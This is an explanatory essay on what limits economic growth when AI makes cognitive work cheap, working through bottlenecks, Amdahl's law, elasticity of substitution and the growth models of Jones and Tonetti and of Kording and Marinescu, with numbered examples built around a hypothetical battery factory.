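# What limits growth when machine intelligence is cheap: physical capital, energy, regulation and trust

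## What does it mean for something other than intelligence to be the bottleneck?

A bottleneck is the step that limits the output of a whole process. If a car plant can assemble a thousand cars a day but paint only four hundred, it can ship only four hundred, and speeding up assembly will not help. Skilled thinking has long been a bottleneck in most large projects because engineers, lawyers and programmers take years to train and charge high fees. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models now write software, draft contracts and build financial forecasts for far less than a specialist would charge. How much this increases economic output depends largely on the steps that these systems do not do, or only partly do, such as pouring concrete, generating electricity, granting permits and winning customers.

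The optimistic view is that AI has made ambitious projects cheaper to start. In *Go start a business* (2026), Jim VandeHei, a co-founder of the news outlet Axios, argues that the only obstacle to starting a company is now the would-be founder, not money or staff. The column lists work that founders used to pay others to do, including legal paperwork, market research, forecasts, branding and a working prototype, and estimates that what once took weeks now takes hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a smaller example in Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026). Someone had used AI to write a program for a niche in one industry and sold it to 50 customers at about $500 a month. Altman said that hiring engineers to write it would have cost millions. Medvi, a telehealth company selling weight-loss drugs, is a much larger example. According to The Week's *Startups*, two brothers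 and some contractors took it to $401 million in sales in 2025, using AI to write the code and advertisements and handle customer service.

These businesses are mostly software and marketing. For a company that makes physical things, VandeHei's column suggests using AI to draft letters to suppliers, which doesn't provide the supplies themselves. *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI* (Kirgis, 2026) also claims that motivation and will are the only remaining obstacles, but adds, "well, plus the physical world."

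A given level of AI ability gets cheaper quickly, so "cheap" describes what AI could already do a year or two ago better than it describes the newest models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) illustrates. Test scores may somewhat overstate the ability of the cheap models, because small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on tests than elsewhere. *The Price of Progress* also found that the cost of running the newest models rose three- to eighteenfold a year, as they grew larger and reasoned at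 greater length.

### A battery factory in five parts

The work of opening a battery factory falls roughly into thinking (cell design, plant layout, control software, the business plan), building, getting permission, arranging finance and selling. AI makes the thinking cheap, but it helps with only minor parts of the rest. For example, it can draft a permit application but cannot grant the permit.

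Thinking and building are *complements*, meaning that the company needs both and plenty of one does not make up for a lack of the other. Even with a hundred brilliant factory designs, it cannot make batteries without electricians. In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the example of an air force that has run out of planes, where hiring more pilots does little. He suggested asking about intelligence what economists ask about labour or land: how much one more unit adds and which other inputs limit it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1, and combine only in fixed proportions when it is zero. Real factories are rarely that rigid, since a cleverer design may need less steel or fewer electricians.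 A good part of the disagreement over AI and growth is about how far such substitution can go.

A *binding constraint* is the input whose shortage currently limits total output, so that adding more of anything else helps little. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) made the term popular among development economists. The paper deals with poor countries that have many problems and governments able to fix only a few. It gives each obstacle a number, λ, for how much welfare would rise if that obstacle shrank slightly (ignoring knock-on effects), and advises starting with the largest λ. This number is a *shadow price*, the value of one more unit of a scarce input to someone who lacks it. A large obstacle can have a small λ. For example, a country that taxes foreign borrowing very heavily may gain almost nothing by scrapping the tax if its firms see little worth investing in.

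Suppose, using invented numbers, that the factory's detailed design takes 12 months, the permit 18 and construction 24, and that construction can't start until the design and permit are both finished. If the permit office accepts an outline, the design and permit can proceed at the same time, and the factory opens after 42 months. An AI that finishes the design overnight then saves no time, while getting the permit a month sooner brings production forward by a month, which is worth perhaps $10 million. If the office requires the full design first, the factory takes 54 months and the same AI cuts that to 42, so the time it saves depends on the permit office's rule.

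A *weak link* is an essential task that is still slow or costly and so holds back everything that depends on it. The classic case is the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 because a brittle rubber seal failed. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the whole economy this way, with total output no larger than that of the weakest task, however abundant the others are. The battery company may have several weak links at once, such as a slow permit office and a shortage of electricians, though usually only one limits output at a given moment. Whoever controls a weak link tends to earn well from it. In a February 2026 talk, the economist Charles Jones gave as one example the Dutch company ASML, whose machines are used to make computer chips.

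The *Baumol effect*, named after the economist William Baumol, is the tendency of activities whose productivity grows slowly to become relatively more expensive as the rest of the economy speeds up. If design gets ten times cheaper and construction doesn't change, an hour of an electrician's work trades for ten times as much design work as before, even though the electrician is no more productive. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes an imaginary economy that only writes articles and constructs buildings. If writing became a hundred times faster, that economy might only double in size, because articles can't replace buildings. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a similar example from computing. A desktop machine now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its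 owner is not 100 million times more productive.

### Amdahl's law

How much a cheap part helps the whole is a matter of arithmetic, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl set out in 1967 for machines with many processors. If a fraction f of a job gets k times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole job gets faster by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives an example in which producing candidate designs takes a fifth of the total time and AI makes that step 20 times faster. The whole job then becomes 1 / (0.8 + 0.01) = 1.235 times faster. An infinitely fast AI would make it 1.25 times faster, so the 20-fold speedup already provides nearly all the possible gain.

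The same calculation works for output as well as speed. If machines do a share s of the work for free and the people who did it move to the remaining work, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Suppose the battery company has 900 staff, 300 of whom do the thinking, and opens two factories a year. If machines take over the thinking, all 900 people can do the work that 600 did before, and the company opens three factories a year, or 1.5 times as many. If thinking had taken nine tenths of the staff, the remaining work would go from 90 people to 900, and output would rise tenfold.

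Output rises very steeply as the share of work AI can do approaches 100%. Raising that share from 90% to 95% doubles output, from 10 times its original level to 20 times. Two people who disagree only slightly about the share may therefore disagree enormously about growth, even if both use the formula correctly.

However, it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the freed staff can do the other jobs. If the cell designers cannot wire a building, the company still opens two factories a year and saves a third of its wage bill. The second is that more staff would speed up the remaining work, but they cannot shorten a compulsory 90-day public consultation. Real projects also carry out some steps at the same time, as *Between Spark and Silicon* acknowledges, so their duration depends on the longest chain of steps that have to wait for each other.

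*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's formula to AI agents working under a person, but it also presents a more hopeful counterpoint known as Gustafson's law: use the extra capacity to take on more projects in the same time, instead of finishing one project sooner. The cost-of-ambition claim looks strongest here. Altman's program for 50 customers replaced no existing project, since nobody would have paid engineers to write it. The battery company can likewise design ten factories for ten sites, but one permit officer may then have to review all ten applications.

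### Four signs that a limit binds

Economists can't observe a shadow price directly, so they look for indirect evidence of it. The Growth Lab at Harvard, which runs such tests in its country studies, expects a binding constraint to be in short supply and therefore expensive. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) is a guide to the method. Four signs are also useful for AI, though each can mislead: the price of the scarce thing rises, a queue forms, people pay heavily to get around the limit, and output jumps when someone relaxes it.

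If a shortage of electricians is holding up battery factories, electricians' wages should rise faster than other people's. But a high price can also come from a monopoly, a tax or inefficiency. McCulloch and Zileviciute (2017), in *Is Electricity Supply a Binding Constraint to Economic Growth in Developing Countries?*, reviewed 55 country studies. More than 40% of the studies named electricity as a binding constraint, but high electricity prices were not a reliable sign of one. Prices can also fail to show a real constraint, because some scarce things have no market price. A permit costs the same small fee whether it takes a month or three years. A shortage of finance is especially hard to diagnose. After more than a decade of such studies, Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues report in *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth* that such a shortage is often hard to disprove. A factory that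 no bank will fund looks short of money even when the banks are refusing because they expect its permit to be denied.

When a price cannot rise, a queue usually forms. Its length can overstate the shortage, because applicants with no firm plans will join if it costs little, or understate it, because others never apply. A shortage can also be the result of growth. McCulloch and Zileviciute note that Tanzania grew by more than 7% a year with an electrification rate of 24%. Growth made factories and households want more power, and the economy kept growing even though they didn't have enough.

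Spending money to get around a limit is stronger evidence than complaining about it, because people are using their own money. A firm that buys diesel generators shows how much it values reliable power. But some of this spending only changes who goes first. If the battery company hires lobbyists to move its application up the pile, another company's moves down and the country gets no extra factory. The absence of such spending also proves little, because money can't remove some limits. A carmaker may want to see a ten-year record of cells not catching fire, which a new company cannot buy.

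The closest thing to an experimental test of a bottleneck is to relax the limit and see whether output jumps. Something like this has already happened with research. The share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, according to *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank, yet productivity growth stayed weak. A shortage of thinkers therefore does not seem to be what held growth back. EIG describes two explanations, which differ on whether more researchers would help. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that ideas are getting harder to find: keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes 18 times the research effort it took in 1971. If so, the extra researchers were needed just to maintain the pace of progress, and a vast supply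 of artificial ones would be just what is needed. Teresa Fort and colleagues, using four decades of company data, found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as before and turn them into growth about as well. In their account, something common to all firms is slowing growth, and more researchers, human or artificial, would not necessarily remove it.

A missing jump has other possible causes. Relaxing one limit may only expose the next. If the number of electricians doubles, for example, a factory may still have to wait for its permit. Intelligence itself may also have diminishing returns, a conjecture by the AI researcher François Chollet that the economics writer Noah Smith discusses on Noahpinion. On this view, extra intelligence eventually stops helping because only so much can be learned from the available facts. The result would look much like a bottleneck, with brilliant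 machines and a world that has barely changed, but approving every permit in the country would not fix it. Smith thinks AI could still bring large gains, because it is easy to copy and can learn the thousands of small tricks that make a factory run well.

### Making intelligence and using it

Chips and electricity limit how much machine intelligence the world can produce, while factories, law, trust and customers limit what people can do with it. Buying more chips adds much useful work only when production is the bottleneck. Otherwise it makes machine intelligence even cheaper, and the money would do more good if spent on training electricians or hiring permit officers.

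According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the latest year. Demand may be growing even faster, so there could still be a shortage. The two kinds of limit can also overlap, since a data centre and a battery factory may both be waiting for the same substation.

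It also matters whether a limit delays growth or caps it permanently. If a permit takes 18 months, every factory opens 18 months late, but a company that applies every month will still open one every month after the first wait. If the permit office can process only four applications a year, it caps the number of permits at four a year until it hires more staff. Other limits look more lasting. AI will not create more land or natural resources, as the blog Conversable Economist observes in a summary of Jones's work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) restates the economist Pascual Restrepo's formal definition, under which a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only if the amount of that task, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit.

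It may take more than a lifetime of growth data to tell whether a bottleneck is delaying growth or capping it. Jones and Tonetti simulate three futures. In one, machines eventually take over every task and growth explodes. In another, people keep a small set of tasks forever and growth ends up slow. The third falls in between. Output per person looks remarkably similar in all three for the first 75 years. Their draft is preliminary and relies on ChatGPT's estimates of how much work machines have taken over so far, so the numbers may well change. If the pattern holds, decades of modest growth would be consistent with either a delay or a ceiling. Better evidence would come from studying the limits directly, by measuring how quickly people are adding electricians or power lines and finding out what stops them from going faster.

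## How much does output rise if thinking becomes nearly free and nothing else does?

Amdahl's law treats the slow parts of a job as fixed, but a company can often manage with a little less of one thing if it has much more of another. With unlimited free design work, the battery company could compare thousands of plant layouts and pick the one that needs the fewest electricians. To allow for this, economists use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, a formula that turns amounts of several inputs into an amount of output. With just two inputs, thinking (T) and building (B), it is

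Y = [a·T^ρ + (1 − a)·B^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is output, a is the weight on thinking, between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The formula raises each input to the power ρ, takes the weighted average, and raises the result to the power 1/ρ. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and negative powers turn large numbers into small ones. As thinking becomes more plentiful, its term therefore shrinks towards zero, and output comes to depend only on the amount of building. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, and enough thinking can raise output to any level without any more building.

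The arithmetic is easiest at σ = 0.5, where ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(a/T + (1 − a)/B), which is Amdahl's formula in different notation. If a is a third and the company starts with one unit of each input, output starts at 1. Doubling thinking then raises output to 1.2, ten times as much raises it to 1.43, and an infinite amount raises it to 1.5.

### A third of the work for free

Let s be the share of all spending that goes to thinking. In competitive markets, s is also thinking's share of the sum inside the brackets, a·T^ρ/Y^ρ. When thinking becomes unlimited, its term disappears, which leaves a fraction 1 − s of the old sum. Undoing the power then gives

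new output / old output = (1 − s)^(1/ρ) = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

Jones and Tonetti use this formula in the March 2026 draft of their paper to estimate how much output would rise if machines did all cognitive work with infinite productivity. About two thirds of American GDP goes to workers, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is a third. With σ at 0.3, output rises by only 19% (they print a factor of 1.18).

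The calculation leaves all the other inputs where they were, as if the people who used to do the thinking had gone home. Suppose instead that the economy consists of many equally weighted tasks and that everyone who worked on the free ones moves to the rest. The remaining tasks then have 1/(1 − s) times as many people and machines each, which multiplies output by 1/(1 − s) again. The total gain becomes

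(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)),

or 1.78 with the same numbers. So the difference between 19% and 78% depends on whether programmers and lawyers can become electricians and nurses. Since retraining takes years, the gain would probably start near the lower figure and move towards the higher one.

Both gains are very sensitive to σ. With a third of the work free, output rises by these factors:

| σ | Freed inputs stay put | Freed inputs move to the remaining tasks |
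|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.66 |
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 3.38 | 5.06 |
| 0.9 | 38 | 58 |

At σ = 0, the two columns match the two outcomes for the battery company with 900 staff. It gets no extra factories if the designers can't do other work, and 50% more if they can. At σ = 1, the gain is infinite. In their January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) used σ = 0.5 and got a gain of 50%. By March they had lowered σ to 0.3, and most of that gain disappeared.

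Even a 19% rise in output, spread over a decade, would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, nearly doubling the usual American rate of 2%. But the rise would happen only once, so after that decade growth would go back to the pace set by everything else.

A smaller s gives a much smaller gain in output. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by 2% if σ is 0.5 and by 0.9% if σ is 0.3. These estimates assume that better software doesn't speed up research or help machines take over other kinds of work.

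### How large is σ?

Nobody has directly measured σ between thinking and everything else. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 mainly because of studies of how easily machines replace workers in general. A 2022 review of these studies by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues supports an average of 0.3, and the other studies they cite give 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates should be too high for Jones and Tonetti's purpose, because they include cases where a company hands a whole task from people to machines, while σ covers only how well more of one task makes up for less of another. So 0.3 is a reasonable guess, but 0.5 is also within the range, and would make the gain from free thinking more than twice as large.

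Jones's other evidence comes from computers. In a CES economy, when one input becomes far more plentiful than the others, its share of total income rises if σ is above 1 and falls if σ is below 1. Computing power has grown enormously, but computers' share of American business income has fallen to 3.0%, from about 3.7% before the dot-com boom and a peak of 4.3% around 2000. The share fell because computers got cheaper faster than people found new uses for them.

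This is good evidence that σ has been below 1 for computing, because computers were also taking over more tasks during those years, which should have pushed their share up. But it doesn't show how far below 1 σ has been. The official figures that Jones and Tonetti use also date from December 2024, before much of the recent spending on AI chips.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones explains that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. An AI that could also choose the hypothesis would remove that weak link, so the history of computers may understate what AI can do, but the experiment would still have to be run.

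### Seventy years of machines taking over tasks

The calculations so far assume a fixed list of free tasks, but machines keep taking over new tasks. Most of Jones and Tonetti's paper is about how much this has mattered since 1950.

In their model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task, so companies use whichever is cheaper. Between tasks, σ is below 1, so every task is essential. The list of tasks never changes, although the methods do. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which people invent new products that require new tasks, but dropped it because it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions.

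One result sounds odd at first: the switch from a person to a machine adds nothing to productivity on the day it happens. If a crew digs a trench for $100, a company starts using a digging machine when the machine's cost also falls to $100, and at that moment it saves nothing. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps getting cheaper and the crew doesn't. Growth in productivity is therefore roughly

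baseline improvement + (machines' share of income) × (how much faster machines improve than people).

Productivity in American private business grew 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, after allowing for growth in the number of workers and machines. Machines and other capital received 35% of income on average. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, which would have added at least 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.3 points, to annual productivity growth. Subtracting this from 1.2% leaves a baseline of −0.1% or less, which includes people getting better at their tasks. On these figures, better machines account for essentially all of the productivity growth.

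Jones and Tonetti imagine a world in which machines stopped taking over new tasks in 1950 but kept improving at their actual rate on the tasks they already did. At least 87% of productivity growth since 1950 disappears, because the tasks people still do hold back output. The machines' share of income falls to almost zero, compared with 42% in reality. The losses are smaller in individual industries. Stopping the spread to new tasks in 1987 removes about half of productivity growth in retail and software, 57% in car making and 20% in computers. In farming, stopping it in 1950 removes 28%.

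The thought experiment probably exaggerates somewhat, because inventors who couldn't use machines on new tasks would have put their effort elsewhere. The 87% also depends on σ, falling to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rising to 134% if σ is 0.5. The 134% figure would mean that productivity fell after 1950.

The weakest part of the exercise is the count of automated tasks. No statistical agency records it, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool rather than research assistants. They asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each sector that people could do and that existed both in 1950 and today, then to estimate what percentage of each task machines did in each decade. The average for private business rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the work that people were still doing.

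Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and in their January draft they described it as the key weak link in their results. The worry is justified, because if machines took over tasks at only half the rate ChatGPT reported, the minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the March draft gives no figure for the growth lost in the freeze. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, but that won't reveal an error that ChatGPT makes every time.

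The accounting also needs an assumption about which tasks machines take first. Jones and Tonetti assume that machines start with tasks that, on average, use the most labour. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to do well at things people find hard, such as chess, and badly at things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects.

### Two simulations to 2060

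To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on finding new ideas, which improve the machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to spend on research. This feedback speeds up growth, although the remaining weak links slow it.

In one of the model's two projections from 2020, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Income per person in 2060 is then 13% higher than it would be with steady 2% growth, or 2.5 times its 2020 level instead of 2.2 times. The growth rate reaches only 2.5% by 2075.

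If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the model, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This impossible result arises because the model includes only people, machines and ideas, with no land, energy or raw materials that could run short. If the faster improvement began in 2030, income would become infinite roughly ten years later.

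Jones and Tonetti see these as two extremes and think the real future will likely be a mix. Both use a σ of 0.3, so the weak links are equally essential in each, and the gap between them comes from how fast machines improve. Someone who thinks robots and laboratory equipment will soon improve as fast as chips can therefore accept the weak-link model and still expect explosive growth.

For the historical pattern, the estimated gain by 2060 was 19% in the January draft, 13% in the March draft and 15% in slides Jones presented in May. In the fast simulation, growth in 2040 was almost 10% in the March draft and later 13%. The latest version sets σ at 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post that forecasts much faster growth because of robots. The 2060 gain has stayed fairly steady even though σ fell from 0.5 to 0.2, probably because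 Jones and Tonetti refit the model to the same history each time. A lower σ makes the weak links more restrictive, but it also changes the estimate of how fast machines have been improving.

Jones uses self-driving cars to show how long the last weak links can take to fix. More than 20 years have passed since a driverless car won the American government's 2005 desert race. He also points out that AI could do great damage before every link is strong, because breaking one link is enough. For example, an AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

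### Three possible endings

The long run depends on what happens to the last few tasks, which is where Jones and Tonetti's three futures differ.

If machines eventually take over every task, human labor no longer limits output. Output then depends only on the number and quality of machines, and it can be reinvested in more and better ones. Growth accelerates rapidly, and all income goes to the owners of capital.

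If people always keep some essential tasks, say 5% of them, growth first speeds up and then slows down. Jones and Tonetti suggest that tasks such as helping a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class may need people for decades. Infinite productivity on the other 95% would multiply output by 20^(σ/(1−σ)), or about 3.6 when σ is 0.3. After that, the economy can grow only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. In this extreme form of the Baumol effect, almost all income goes to workers, because machines are so plentiful that they earn almost nothing.

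In between, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Machines then receive a stable share of income, about 36%, and growth depends on the strength of the feedback between ideas, machines and output. Jones and Tonetti measure it with a number, Φ. If Φ is below 1, each round of feedback is smaller than the one before, and growth settles at

Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ).

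If Φ is above 1, the rounds get larger and growth explodes. The historical pattern gives a Φ of 0.95 and the computer pattern gives 2.06. With population growing at 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 means eventual growth of 19% a year, although the economy would take a very long time to get there. A Φ of 0.9 would mean 9%. In the January slides, Φ was 1.40, and a rough calculation gave infinite income after 178 years. Small changes to the inputs can therefore turn a stable future into an explosive one while barely affecting the forecast for 2060, so the forecasts for the next few decades deserve more weight than the long-run outcomes.

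Whether people keep 5% of tasks forever matters only if those tasks are essential. Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck, which looks at whether the amount or the value of a task has to keep growing along with output, helps to separate the essential ones from the rest. In the CES formula, the value of one more unit of task i is

a_i × (Y/Y_i)^(1/σ),

where Y_i is the amount of the task and a_i its weight. If output keeps growing and the amount of the task doesn't, this value rises forever, so every task in Jones and Tonetti's model is a bottleneck.

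Some work may not limit growth even if only people can ever do it. Suppose a town values live singing at weddings but would use recorded music if no singer were available. The rest of its economy could grow a thousandfold with the same number of singers, and one more singer would not necessarily become a thousand times more valuable. It is harder to say whether kindergarten teaching would limit growth, because that depends on whether parents would accept a substitute and how much the rest of the economy relies on it. So a list of jobs that people will always do doesn't by itself show that growth will stay slow.

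### Plenty of intelligence, not enough machinery

Jones and Tonetti divide work by whether people or machines do it. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, also separate thinking from physical work, which better fits the question of what happens when only thinking becomes cheap. Kording is a computational neuroscientist and Marinescu is a labour economist, and they wanted to explain why their two fields make such different predictions. Kording notes that the price of using a language model halves roughly every six months, while economists look back on 200 years of steady growth through one supposedly revolutionary technology after another.

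The model has an intelligence sector and a physical sector, each with its own workers and capital. The intelligence sector's capital is AI, while the physical sector's includes buildings, vehicles and machine tools. A CES function combines the two sectors' output. AI can grow at the speed of computing, but physical capital and the workforce can't.

If the sectors are complements and physical inputs stay constant, the returns to intelligence shrink as it becomes more plentiful, which Kording and Marinescu call *intelligence saturation*. Suppose the two sectors have equal weight and start with equal amounts, σ is 0.5, and the physical sector stays fixed. Doubling intelligence then raises output by 33%. Once there is ten times as much intelligence as at the start, another doubling adds 5%, and at a hundred times it adds 0.5%. Output can never exceed twice its starting level. If the price of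 intelligence halves every six months and spending on it stays the same, output gets most of the way to this ceiling in three and a half years.

But the ceiling rises as the physical sector grows. If the physical sector doubles, output can double again, so the whole economy ends up growing at close to the physical sector's rate. AI could raise that rate by designing better machines or controlling robots. Once output nears the ceiling, the speed of building things matters much more than the speed of further progress in thinking.

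In Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, wages first rise and then fall as AI takes over more of the thinking. In Penn SP2's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*, Marinescu warns that wage growth may slow once AI does about a third of cognitive tasks.

In a deliberately rigid example, an economy has 1,000 workers and enough tools for 600 builders. Each unit of output takes one thinker and one builder. At first, 500 people think and 500 build, so they make 500 units. Because there are spare tools, their owners can charge almost nothing for them, and each worker earns about half a unit. Then AI takes over a third of the thinking for free. Now 400 thinkers can keep 600 builders busy, output rises to 600 units, and each worker earns 0.6 units. If AI takes over still more thinking, output stays at 600 because every tool is already in use, and making it takes fewer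 than 1,000 people. Those who lose thinking jobs compete for building jobs, but there are no spare tools. Wages fall, and the income goes to the tools' owners.

In this example wages collapse as soon as the tools run out. If workers could partly substitute for tools, wages would fall more gradually, since a builder without a crane can still do something useful. More tools would raise wages again by making workers scarce. Wages therefore depend on how quickly AI takes over thinking compared with how quickly the economy builds physical equipment, and they are more likely to fall if AI moves much faster.

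Jones applies similar reasoning to single occupations. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, and when a machine does that part faster, the rest becomes more valuable. Jones argues that AI can raise pay when it does 75% of the tasks in a job but lowers it when it does all of them, which he expects to happen to Uber drivers.

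## Why do some researchers expect the limits to give way?

Jones and Tonetti's slower projection leaves people only 13% richer in 2060 than steady 2% growth would. Many AI researchers expect a much larger and earlier effect. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of this gap to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint on growth.

Optimists make three main arguments in reply: that estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution, rely on past data that AI is making outdated, that machines will take over the remaining tasks far faster than before, and that the people they replace can work on whatever is still scarce.

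### Is σ out of date?

Economists estimated σ from decades in which machines could not do most tasks. Coey objects that Jones and Tonetti fit their model to more than 40 years of data, which can't reflect what people have learned about AI in the last three to five years. Coey's examples concern research rather than σ. AI may help scientists find and recombine earlier work and choose better experiments, so the same research effort would produce more ideas than the old data imply.

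The objection is weaker than it looks for σ itself, because σ doesn't depend on who does the tasks. A battery factory needs wiring whether an electrician or a robot installs it. A capable robot would end the shortage of electricians but wouldn't change σ. AI could raise σ by finding designs that need less wiring, but nobody knows how often it will.

Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. That is too strong, since a shortage of electricity would still hold back everything that runs on it. But companies can build more power stations, so that shortage would be easier to fix than a shortage of human workers such as electricians.

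Researchers also disagree about the value of σ. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use a review that puts σ between machines and workers at 0.45 to 0.87. If people keep a tenth of all tasks and all workers move to those tasks, a σ of 0.5 lets output rise 100-fold. Like the studies that Jones and Tonetti cite, the review probably overstates σ between tasks, so 0.3 is a safer assumption, and it still allows a 27-fold rise.

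### How quickly the last tasks go

Bayesian Investor attributes the slow growth in Jones's results almost entirely to the low σ and hardly at all to slow automation. The blogger's own forecast nevertheless depends on fast automation. The blogger expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, whereas Jones's slower projection implies the 2040s or later. On that earlier timeline, the blogger expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case.

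σ and speed work together. As Jones and Tonetti's two projections show, speed alone can turn modest growth into explosive growth. It can do so because σ is low: when every task is essential, the last few to go are worth the most.

The effect on growth depends on whether machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks or of the original list. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950 machines have taken over about 1.7% a year of the work people were still doing. If machines did that work for free and the freed people moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise at a steady rate of about 2.5% a year at a σ of 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a pattern in which machines take over 1% of the original list every year. Under the same assumptions, going from 20% of tasks left to 19% raises output by 8%, going from 5% to 4% raises it by 38%, and going from 2% to 1% multiplies it by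 2.7. Real gains would be smaller, because machine work is never free or unlimited. Jones likewise expects growth to speed up late, only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

The pace at which the last tasks are automated, whether steady or spread over decades, is therefore crucial. Coey expects companies to aim their research at bottlenecks, because that is where the profits are. In Jones and Tonetti's model, companies can't target bottlenecks, because a single stock of ideas improves every task at once. The economist Matt Clancy accepts that research follows profit but doubts that this changes much. In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu, he points out that inventors have always had this incentive, yet American growth stayed near 2% for a century.

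Besiroglu answers that earlier machines each automated a small part of production, and engineers had to design every one and rearrange the factory around it. An AI that could do anything a person can would take over many tasks at once, and its developers could buy computing power much faster than anyone can train engineers. A recent growth model by Tom Davidson and colleagues partly supports this argument. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), the model shows that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes one way automation might keep advancing. Tasks that attract more machines produce more data, which makes the machines more productive. Even when tasks are complements, the spread of automation then outweighs the Baumol effect, and the machines' share of income rises.

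This is easier to believe for office work than for physical work such as wiring a building. The blogger Bayesian Investor relies on measurements by METR, an AI evaluation group, which show that AI can complete longer and longer tasks. Most of those tasks involve software, and he or she simply asserts that the trend carries over to physical tasks.

### One task in twenty

Binder (2026) calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that if machines could do everything except one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a factor of 3.6 for the same case, and Erdil and Besiroglu get 89.

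If machines do the work of all but 45 of the battery company's 900 staff, or one twentieth, and the other 855 learn to do what those 45 do, the company has 20 times as many people on the remaining job. It can then open 40 factories a year instead of two. Binder assumes production methods stay as they were in 2017, so each factory needs the same amount of every kind of work, which amounts to a σ of zero.

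In the calculation that gives 3.6, the 45 people get no help. Output still rises because, with σ at 0.3, unlimited machine work on the other tasks partly makes up for the shortage. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for both help and this substitution, with a σ of a third.

| σ | The 5% of tasks gets no extra people | Everyone moves to the 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 1/3 | 4.5 | 89 |

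Moving people matters far more here than the choice of σ. Binder's twentyfold figure is also a ceiling, which the economy would take years to reach because it would first need 20 times as many machines, mines and power stations. The figures of 3.6 and 89 assume that unlimited machine work is available immediately. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that if AI could add only nine times the work that people now put into each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with everything automated. They estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers.

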